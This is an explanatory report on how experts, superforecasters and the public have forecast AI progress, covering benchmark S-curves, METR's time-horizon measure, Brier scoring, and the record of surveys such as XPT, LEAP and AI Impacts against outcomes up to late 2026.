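# Why the public, workers, policymakers and experts misjudge the pace of AI progress

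## How the pace of AI progress is measured and how a forecast of it is scored

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of how fast AI systems will improve and what they will change. Forecasters have more often expected too little than too much. Around the start of 2025, 421 people who followed AI closely predicted the combined annualised revenue of three American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, at the end of that year. Their median forecast was $16 billion, even though half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The research organisation Epoch AI scored the survey and found that the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

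People outside the field have to make the same kind of estimate, usually without being surveyed. A student choosing a degree, a translator deciding whether to retrain and a legislator drafting a law that will take years to come into force all act on some guess about what AI will do in a few years. Experts (AI researchers, engineers and economists who study the technology) make such guesses for a living, but the outcome affects them too. Coding and machine learning, where AI has made some of its clearest gains, are a large part of their jobs.

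### Benchmarks and their S-shaped curves

AI capability means what a system can do when tested. Most forecasts of it concern a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score different systems. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real software problems from the code-hosting site GitHub, and a system's score is the share it solves.

Scores on such a test tend to follow an S-shaped curve over time. Item-response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around school exams, explains why by modeling the chance of solving a task as a function of the gap between the solver's ability and the task's difficulty. If all the tasks are equally hard and AI systems' ability rises by the same amount each year, the usual logistic function might give scores of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The same yearly gain in ability adds 10 points at first, 38 in each of the next two years, and 10 in the last.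 Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which stretches the curve but doesn't remove its S shape.

A benchmark score stuck near zero may therefore not stay there for long. The record on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 2% when Epoch AI first asked its respondents about it. OpenAI's o3 model then raised it to 24%, and by the end of 2025 it was 40.7%. Scores near the top of the curve are also hard to forecast. SWE-bench Verified had already reached 71.7%, and some respondents argued that it would soon approach its practical ceiling of about 90% because scores climb quickly through the steep middle of the S-curve. The median forecast was 88%, but the score reached only 80.9%, and Epoch AI had no firm explanation for the shortfall.

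A benchmark also stops separating good systems from better ones when scores approach its maximum. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models and then checked by researchers, estimates that a leading benchmark usually stays useful for less than two years. Forecasters looking five years ahead therefore can't rely on today's tests alone.

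### Time horizons

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, wanted a measure of AI progress without a 100% ceiling, so it chose human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

The procedure starts with people. METR pays software engineers, machine-learning specialists and security professionals to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI system then attempts every task several times. Next METR fits a curve linking the probability of success, p, to task length, t:

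log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here α reflects the system's ability and β how sharply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

A two-hour time horizon is easy to misread. It refers to tasks that would take a person new to the project, such as a freelancer on the first day, about two hours. AI agents usually finish such tasks several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across these tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

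Horizons have grown at a roughly constant percentage rate, so evaluators describe their growth by a doubling time. If the horizon is H today and the doubling time is d months, the horizon after m months will be H × 2^(m/d). Kwa and colleagues estimated d at about seven months from 2019 onward. METR's measurements for some leading models since then appear below, on the 2025 task set and on the larger one that replaced it in January 2026.

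| Model | First reading | 2025 task set | January 2026 task set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

In November 2026 METR published results on a further set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A forecast that started from one hour in March 2025 and used the seven-month doubling time would have predicted a little over seven hours (2^(20/7)) by November 2026.

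The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tests, however, and the choice of tasks affects the results. When METR (2026) moved from 170 tasks to 228 that January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because the new set gave lower estimates for old models (57% lower for one version of GPT-4) and higher ones for recent models. The new set is weakest on long tasks, as METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it thought would take eight hours or more. METR warned that estimates above 16 hours on this set were unreliable.

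Outside statisticians have since checked the method. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, but that the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way. If that factor held for the November figure, 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 human minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The paper did not dispute the exponential growth. I think the speed of the trend is fairly reliable for software tasks, but any single horizon is uncertain.

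### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster answers a yes-or-no question with a probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

Epoch AI's survey had three such questions with clear answers. OpenAI grades how dangerous its models' abilities are, and respondents estimated the chance that each of three grades would rise during 2025. Their median answers were 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. All three grades rose. The squared errors are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and most of the total comes from the weapons question. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

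To forecast a quantity, such as revenue or a benchmark score, a forecaster gives a median, the value they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below. A group's median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. Comparing the median with the outcome shows whether the forecast was too high or too low, and by how much.

A single apparent miss is weak evidence that a forecaster misjudged the pace of AI progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Five weeks later METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. METR's best measurement in November was 27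 hours. The comparison is loose because the tasks had changed, but the first forecast appears to have been close and the revised one too high.

Overconfidence is a separate fault, in which a forecaster's ranges are too narrow. Cotra's January range ran from 15 hours at the 20th percentile to 40 hours at the 80th. For a well-calibrated forecaster, 60% of outcomes should fall between those two percentiles. If only 30% do, with as many misses above as below, the forecaster is overconfident but not biased towards slow or fast progress.

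A member of the public who expects slower progress than AI researchers do is not necessarily wrong, and only the outcome can settle the disagreement. Experts also disagree among themselves. Sarma and colleagues noted that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data, and that few AI forecasts have come due. Until more do, revisions can hint at whether forecasts are biased. Between two large surveys of AI researchers a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. A single revision of that size can be a reasonable response to new information. If forecasts keep being revised in the same direction, the earlier ones were probably biased the other way.

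A group misjudges the pace of AI when its forecasts show systematic error, meaning that they miss the actual outcomes in the same direction across many questions. It is hard to decide how many questions are enough.

### Why ten misses may be one miss

Suppose a group forecasts ten benchmark scores and all ten outcomes exceed its median forecasts. If the forecasts were unbiased, each outcome had a one-in-two chance of exceeding the median. If the questions were also independent, the chance of all ten doing so was (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, and bias looks like the obvious explanation.

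Forecasting questions about AI are not independent. OpenAI's o3 raised the record on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7% and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%, so one model affected two questions at once. Epoch AI observed that scores on the survey's five benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they all reflect a single underlying capability. In a separate analysis, it found that several measures of capability began improving faster at about the time reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in 2024.

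In a simple model of ten forecast questions, each question has its own random draw, representing luck particular to that benchmark, and all ten share another, representing how hard the next general advance turns out to be. An outcome beats its forecast median when its own draw exceeds the shared one. Each forecast is still unbiased, since either draw is equally likely to be larger. But all ten outcomes beat their medians whenever the shared draw is the lowest of the eleven, which has a 1 in 11 chance. If the questions were independent, the chance would be 1 in 1,024, so a result that would then be overwhelming evidence of bias is only suggestive here.

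Misses spread over several years, or over subjects with little in common, are much stronger evidence of bias than many misses from a single year. In Epoch AI's one-year survey, for example, five of the seven questions with numerical answers came out above the median forecast. Even if the questions were independent, five or more would do so by luck 23% of the time. One of the five, FrontierMath, was barely above the median, with a forecast of 40% and a result of 40.7%.

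### Two things to forecast

The pace of AI capability and the pace of its effects are different things to forecast. Effects are changes in things like jobs, output and revenue, and they depend on firms buying the systems, reorganising work around them and trusting the results. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines able to outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, so confusing the two dates produces a 69-year error.

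Benchmarks also favour work that a computer can mark. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard expected of an employee.

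In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based time horizons at 80% success with those OpenAI and Google had reported from work inside their own companies. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam estimated them from Epoch AI's index rather than using METR's measurements, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. The direction of the gap agrees with METR's own finding that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

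Effects do not necessarily trail capability. Epoch AI's respondents were within a point on FrontierMath, but revenue was about twice what they expected. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but about 0.6% did.

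## What AI experts and skilled forecasters predicted, and what happened

Since 2016, several organisations have asked AI specialists and people with good forecasting records to predict what AI would be able to do by particular dates. Many of those predictions have now come due, and most underestimated the pace of progress, especially in mathematics. However, one group of enthusiasts was close on most benchmarks in 2025, and the heads of AI companies generally expected slightly more progress than there was.

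### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The participants worked through 172 questions in four stages, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

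By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known, and the Institute scored the forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, highlights four AI results. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams from school to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters had given the actual results probabilities of 9.3% on MATH, 7.2% on MMLU and 20.1% on QuALITY, while experts had given them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had thought this 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%. Averaged over the four results, superforecasters gave 9.7% to what happened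 and experts 24.6%.

If the four results were independent, the chance of all of them happening was about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' forecasts and about 2 in 1,000 by the experts'. But a single general advance could have produced all four, and then the chance could be as high as that of the least likely result, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. Bad luck is a poor explanation for the superforecasters' errors under either assumption, but a possible one for the experts'.

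The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Some of their advantage on AI may therefore reflect optimism rather than knowledge.

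Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the 3rd percentile. But individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even that only narrowly beat the no-change algorithm and didn't beat the trend algorithm.

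In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH and MMLU. The forecasters expected the record on MATH to be 12.7% in June 2022, but Google's Minerva model raised it to about 50%. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared several groups' forecasts for later years on the same benchmarks. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a site that gives more weight to users with better records, had both been roughly right about June 2023. The XPT's experts looked less accurate, followed by its superforecasters and then by traders on the prediction platform Hypermind.

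Minerva came out around the start of the tournament. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached. Steinhardt suggested that the superforecasters may have run out of time, and that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard of Minerva. If so, up-to-date information mattered more than forecasting skill.

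The tournament's longer-range forecasts are still open. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) exists, and experts gave 9%. According to the Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters expected by 2060 an "advanced" AI that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test. Accuracy on the 38 scored questions had almost no correlation with participants' views on long-term risk, so it is little help in deciding whose distant forecasts to trust.

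### The monthly panel since 2025

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey it plans to run for three years. When the first results came out, the experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry (20 of them at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions, and the organisers weighted the public's answers to match the US population.

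The panel's economists did not appear more doubtful about AI than its other experts, nor its company employees more optimistic, despite their reputations. Only 32 of 408 comparisons between kinds of expert were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce. Superforecasters' predictions were indistinguishable from experts' on 69% of the questions about the speed of progress, while they expected slower progress on 26% and faster progress on 4%.

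The panel's forecasts in mathematics went out of date fastest. In 2025 only 23% of its experts expected AI to come close to a perfect score on FrontierMath by the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd, a writer who joined the panel that August, compares its forecasts with events in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd had forecast a top score of 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The top score had already passed 32% by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was 94%.

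A similar surprise came with the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar reward. The Institute's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help solve one by 2040. The most confident quarter of experts said at least 81%, and the least confident quarter said 30% or less. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

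For programming, the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult coding problems. In the survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the experts' median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had reached 33%, the score forecast for 2030, within weeks of the survey closing.

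Todd, however, gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%. The test's small size probably explains the difference. According to a reader's comment on the Institute's post, the test had only 15 problems, each worth nearly seven points, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 53% corresponds to eight solved, so Todd's figure probably comes from another model or a later run. The two figures are compatible because the Institute treated 33% as a minimum for a question about the best score in 2026. The median forecast was less than half the actual score by either figure, but a test of 15 problems can't show precisely how large the miss was. According to the same comment, four earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

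In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Institute asked the panel to predict the longest task that any AI model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record for this measure, called a time horizon, was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

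That was above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two, with more than seven months left. A simple extrapolation would have given a higher forecast. In January, METR estimated that the 50% horizon was doubling every 131 days. If the 80% horizon had started at 1.5 hours and doubled at that rate, it would have reached nearly six hours by the end of December. Todd forecast six hours and judged in October that this was on track.

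These early checks are more likely to find forecasts that were too low than ones that were too high. A record score can't fall, so by October 2026 a forecast for December could already be proved too low, but not yet too high. Todd said one of his own forecasts, on the AI companies' revenue, might turn out too high. But the FrontierMath forecasts missed by so much that checking them early makes little difference.

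### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

One of LEAP's questions has a known flaw. Respondents read three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and estimated what share of the panel would then choose each as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could load a dishwasher. The post raised the concern that respondents would anchor on the three scenarios because none showed little or no progress.

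The post also objected that the Institute reported predicted shares of votes as probabilities. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario, and the Institute presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But someone who is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose a scenario gives the same answer, 30%, as someone who is 99% sure, so the chance of the scenario doesn't follow from the answer.

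The Institute changed its report to describe the figures as expected shares of the panel. One of the report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, largely defended the design. The author argued that a respondent who expected very little progress could still choose "slow" as the nearest match, and that other LEAP questions covered the extremes. Some panellists had thought that AI was already at the slow scenario's level in 2025.

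Later events have weakened the complaint that the slow scenario was too ambitious, at least in software and mathematics. METR's 50% horizon for checkable tasks reached 27 hours in November 2026, and in the slow scenario, AI would rarely find new solutions to difficult problems. The complaint about reporting is right whatever happens by 2030.

Panellists have also raised their ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040. The Institute asked them in 2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate it on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved towards the experts, which suggests they thought their earlier answers had been too low.

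### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at leading machine-learning conferences. Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 2,778 in 2023 and more than 1,000 in December 2024.

Researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task barely moved between the first two of these surveys, from 2061 in 2016 to 2060 in 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, in the 2023 survey, the first after ChatGPT's release. According to AI Impacts, the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, depending on the question. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that the expected dates for 21 of 32 narrower tasks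 had also moved earlier.

None of those dates for human-level AI has arrived, but many of the dates for narrower milestones have. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer Scott Alexander found that the 2016 researchers had been about right, dating six milestones too early and six too late. They expected AI to be able to write a high-school history essay by 2023, the year Alexander judged that it could. Only one milestone fell outside the range they were 90% sure of. They had been confident that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

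The 2022 researchers did much worse on the same questions. Nine milestones happened earlier than they expected and none happened later. That count is weak evidence, because Alexander was writing within about a year of the survey, before any of its median dates had passed. Stronger evidence is that the researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and achieved five milestones that they had expected to take between four and ten years. They also predicted that some things AI had already done, such as beating a champion at poker, were still several years away.

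Alexander's explanation draws on Platt's law, a joke that human-level AI is always about 30 years away. He suggests that people who haven't thought hard about a question pick a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the current year. Researchers gave about the same number of years in 2016 and 2022, which fit the progress after the first survey but was far too slow for the progress after the second. But the typical milestone date moved three years later between the surveys, half of the six years it would have moved if the researchers' answers had stayed exactly the same.

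The answers on mathematics look much like Platt's law. In October 2023, according to VentureBeat, researchers expected AI to take 27 years, until about 2050, to solve long-standing open problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. In the December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the median was about 2054, some 30 years away. The date had moved slightly later even though AI had kept improving. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem less than two years after that survey, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with AI followed in November 2026.

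Like the researchers, Todd had not expected such a result so soon, and had put the chance of one by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's rapid progress in mathematics, which he did in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, called that forecast "pure fantasy".

The surveys also have weaknesses. Grace meant the questions about when AI could do every task and every occupation as two wordings of the same question, yet the forecast dates were 77 years apart in 2016 and 69 years apart in 2023. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent gives only a few dates and probabilities, and that analysts must make several judgement calls to turn them into one curve. A four-year shift between surveys may therefore mean little, but a 28-year miss doesn't depend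 on such details.

Sarma and colleagues noted that optimists may also be more likely to enter the field. That bias would lead the researchers to overestimate the pace of progress, but they greatly underestimated it in mathematics.

### Forecasts that were close, or too fast

The website AI Digest's survey of 421 people, which Epoch AI scored, is the best evidence that forecasters can predict benchmark results accurately, but the respondents were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through the social network X and its own newsletter. About three in four said they had worked on or studied AI, mostly for five years or less. Three in four also gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to something like human extinction.

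Their forecasts for 2025 were good on most of the five benchmarks, including FrontierMath and, despite the overshoot, SWE-bench Verified. On RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems scored so that human experts get 1, the median forecast was 1.1 and the best AI score was 1.13. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, they expected 60% and the score was 72.6%. Their one large miss was Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, where they expected 62% and the score was 82%.

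They also judged their own uncertainty well. Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and 70% to 87% of these ranges contained the actual result, depending on which of the five benchmarks they were forecasting. For the AI companies' revenue, only 58% of the ranges did.

The FrontierMath result was partly luck, though. Respondents who answered before OpenAI released o3 gave forecasts well below the final score, while those who answered afterwards gave forecasts somewhat above it, and the combined median fell between the two. The survey's starting point was also too high. It used OpenAI's own figure of 24% for o3, but Epoch AI's testing produced at most about 19%.

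Respondents who expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030 forecast benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. As a group, the 421 respondents were much more optimistic about AI progress than LEAP's panel. Early in 2025, they forecast a FrontierMath score of 40% by the end of that year. Months later, most of LEAP's panel forecast less than 32% for the end of 2026.

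The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, described much faster progress in AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025. AI takes over the work of programmers and then of AI researchers during 2027. The group has since graded its predictions by comparing how far each measure has moved with how far it predicted the measure would move. A score of 100% would mean that events are on schedule, while at 65%, changes predicted to take a year would take about 18 months.

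Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 had predicted. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than they had predicted. The overall estimate depends on the method of averaging: grouping the predictions by category gave 58% to 66%, while counting each one separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August, with more data, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70% to 90%. Todd considers AI 2027 one of the most accurate forecasts, although it described the course of events its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median forecast.

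In November, one measure of AI progress moved ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the AI-driven part of the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, they had published a model whose most aggressive version gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the estimate is right, even people known for expecting fast progress underestimated it.

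Company leaders have made the boldest forecasts, and LEAP's organisers collected several. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second term. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years. For comparison, LEAP's median expert in 2026 expected an AI that could outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job to arrive in 2050.

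Those three forecasts are still open, so the record so far comes from shorter-range ones. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would be smarter than any single person by the end of 2025, and it wasn't. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, counts this as a miss, along with Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Only five of the 12 forecasts the site tracks had come due, and it chooses the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably more likely than most to fail.

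Todd judges the leaders less harshly, saying they were only slightly too optimistic and that something they expected in six months usually took six to 18. A delay of up to a year is a large error for a firm planning its next product but a small one for a government drafting a law. It is also much smaller than the researchers' error on mathematics.

### Forecasts and outcomes compared

The table gives median forecasts, except where it shows a probability or one person's or organisation's prediction. SF stands for superforecasters and E for experts.

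| Who, and when | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | Olympiad gold for AI by 2025 | SF 2.3%, E 8.6% likely | Achieved in July 2025 |
| XPT, 2022 | MATH result | SF 9.3%, E 21.4% likely | Occurred |
| XPT, 2022 | MMLU result | SF 7.2%, E 25% likely | Occurred |
| XPT, 2022 | QuALITY result | SF 20.1%, E 43.5% likely | Occurred |
| XPT, 2022 | Cost of green hydrogen in 2024, per kg | SF $4.50, E $3.50 | $7.50 |
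| XPT, 2022 | Carbon dioxide captured from air in 2024, million tonnes | SF 0.32, E 0.60 | 0.01 |
| LEAP experts, late 2025 | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33%, already reached by the end of 2025 |
| LEAP, spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | SF 3.5 hours, E 3.4 hours, public 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Todd, 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
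| AI researchers, 2016 | AI writes a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 |
| AI researchers, 2022 | AI writes a high-school history essay | 2025 | 2023 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a problem of Millennium Prize rank | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| AI Digest respondents, early 2025 | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| AI Digest respondents, early 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
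| AI Digest respondents, early 2025 | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest respondents, early 2025 | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest respondents, early 2025 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Musk, December 2024 | AI smarter than any single person by end of 2025 | "Increasingly likely" | Did not happen |

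## What the public believes AI can do now and expects it to do next

Members of the public can misjudge AI by not knowing what current systems can do, or by knowing that and still expecting too little of the next few years. Someone can make the first error without the second. For example, they may wrongly think that no computer has beaten a poker professional but still expect machines to match people at most jobs by 2040. Americans gave answers of both kinds in a pair of studies from about 2017.

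Few members of the public have made forecasts that can be scored against outcomes. An educated sample of the public answered the 2022 tournament's questions and did much worse than the tournament's participants. Most other surveys compare the public's expectations with those of experts, who have often underestimated progress themselves, so a gap between the two groups doesn't measure the public's error.

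### Knowledge of AI in 2017

For *Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), a doctoral dissertation in business administration, Meikle asked 213 Americans in September 2017 to name the year in which computers or robots would accomplish each of 12 tasks, or to write "never". Machines had clearly done four of the tasks by then and had clearly not done another four. Whether they had done the remaining four depended on who was judging.

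| Task | Had machines done it? | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a person in an image-matching contest | Yes, 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | Yes, 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | Yes, 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | Yes, 2017 | 2020 | 5% |
| Translate as well as a person | Arguable | 2025 | 15% |
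| Write computer programs comparable to people's | Arguable | 2030 | 15% |
| Write news articles that pass as human work | Arguable | 2030 | 29% |
| Produce music that passes as human work | Arguable | 2030 | 30% |
| Host a game show | No | 2030 | 26% |
| Organise a fundraiser | No | 2050 | 41% |
| Write a blockbuster screenplay | No | Never | 52% |
| Found a religion | No | Never | 73% |

More than half of the participants predicted a future date for each of the four tasks that AI had already done. The clearest mistake was about poker. Earlier that year, a program called Libratus had beaten four professionals over 20 days of play, yet the median participant expected such a win in 2020.

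The cancer answer is harder to call wrong. Meikle describes a trial at the University of North Carolina in which IBM's Watson system picked the same treatments as doctors in 99% of 1,000 cases. But choosing a treatment isn't the same as identifying a cancer, and someone who answered 2030 may have been picturing an ordinary hospital. Asking people for a year may also have suggested that the year was in the future. That wouldn't explain why 5% to 15% thought machines would never do things they had already done.

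The median answer for programming among Meikle's participants was 2030, which has turned out to be too late. GPT-5 could already complete about half of METR's two-hour software tasks in August 2025.

### What people think AI can do today

Recent surveys suggest that Americans now have a fairly high opinion of AI's abilities. In November and December 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over through the polling company YouGov and asked how well an AI tool could perform each of 14 workplace tasks. Three in four rated AI at least as good as a person at research, and 44% said the same of service and support, the lowest share for any task.

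Unlike Meikle's questions about finished tasks, these have no single correct answer. Whether AI does research as well as people depends on the research and the people, so the 75% figure shows that respondents think highly of AI, not necessarily that they are right. Some people may rate it too highly. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) found that between 63% and 70% of those asked, depending on the subject, at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information on matters such as health, elections and the law. A person can trust a chatbot's facts too much and still not know that an AI agent can finish a day's programming unaided.

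Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) offer a better check in *The AI expectations gap*, because they asked mostly the same questions of the public and of Anthropic staff, who work with the newest systems every day. One set of questions listed eight tasks, from writing a routine email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and asked when AI would be able to do each as well as a skilled expert. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

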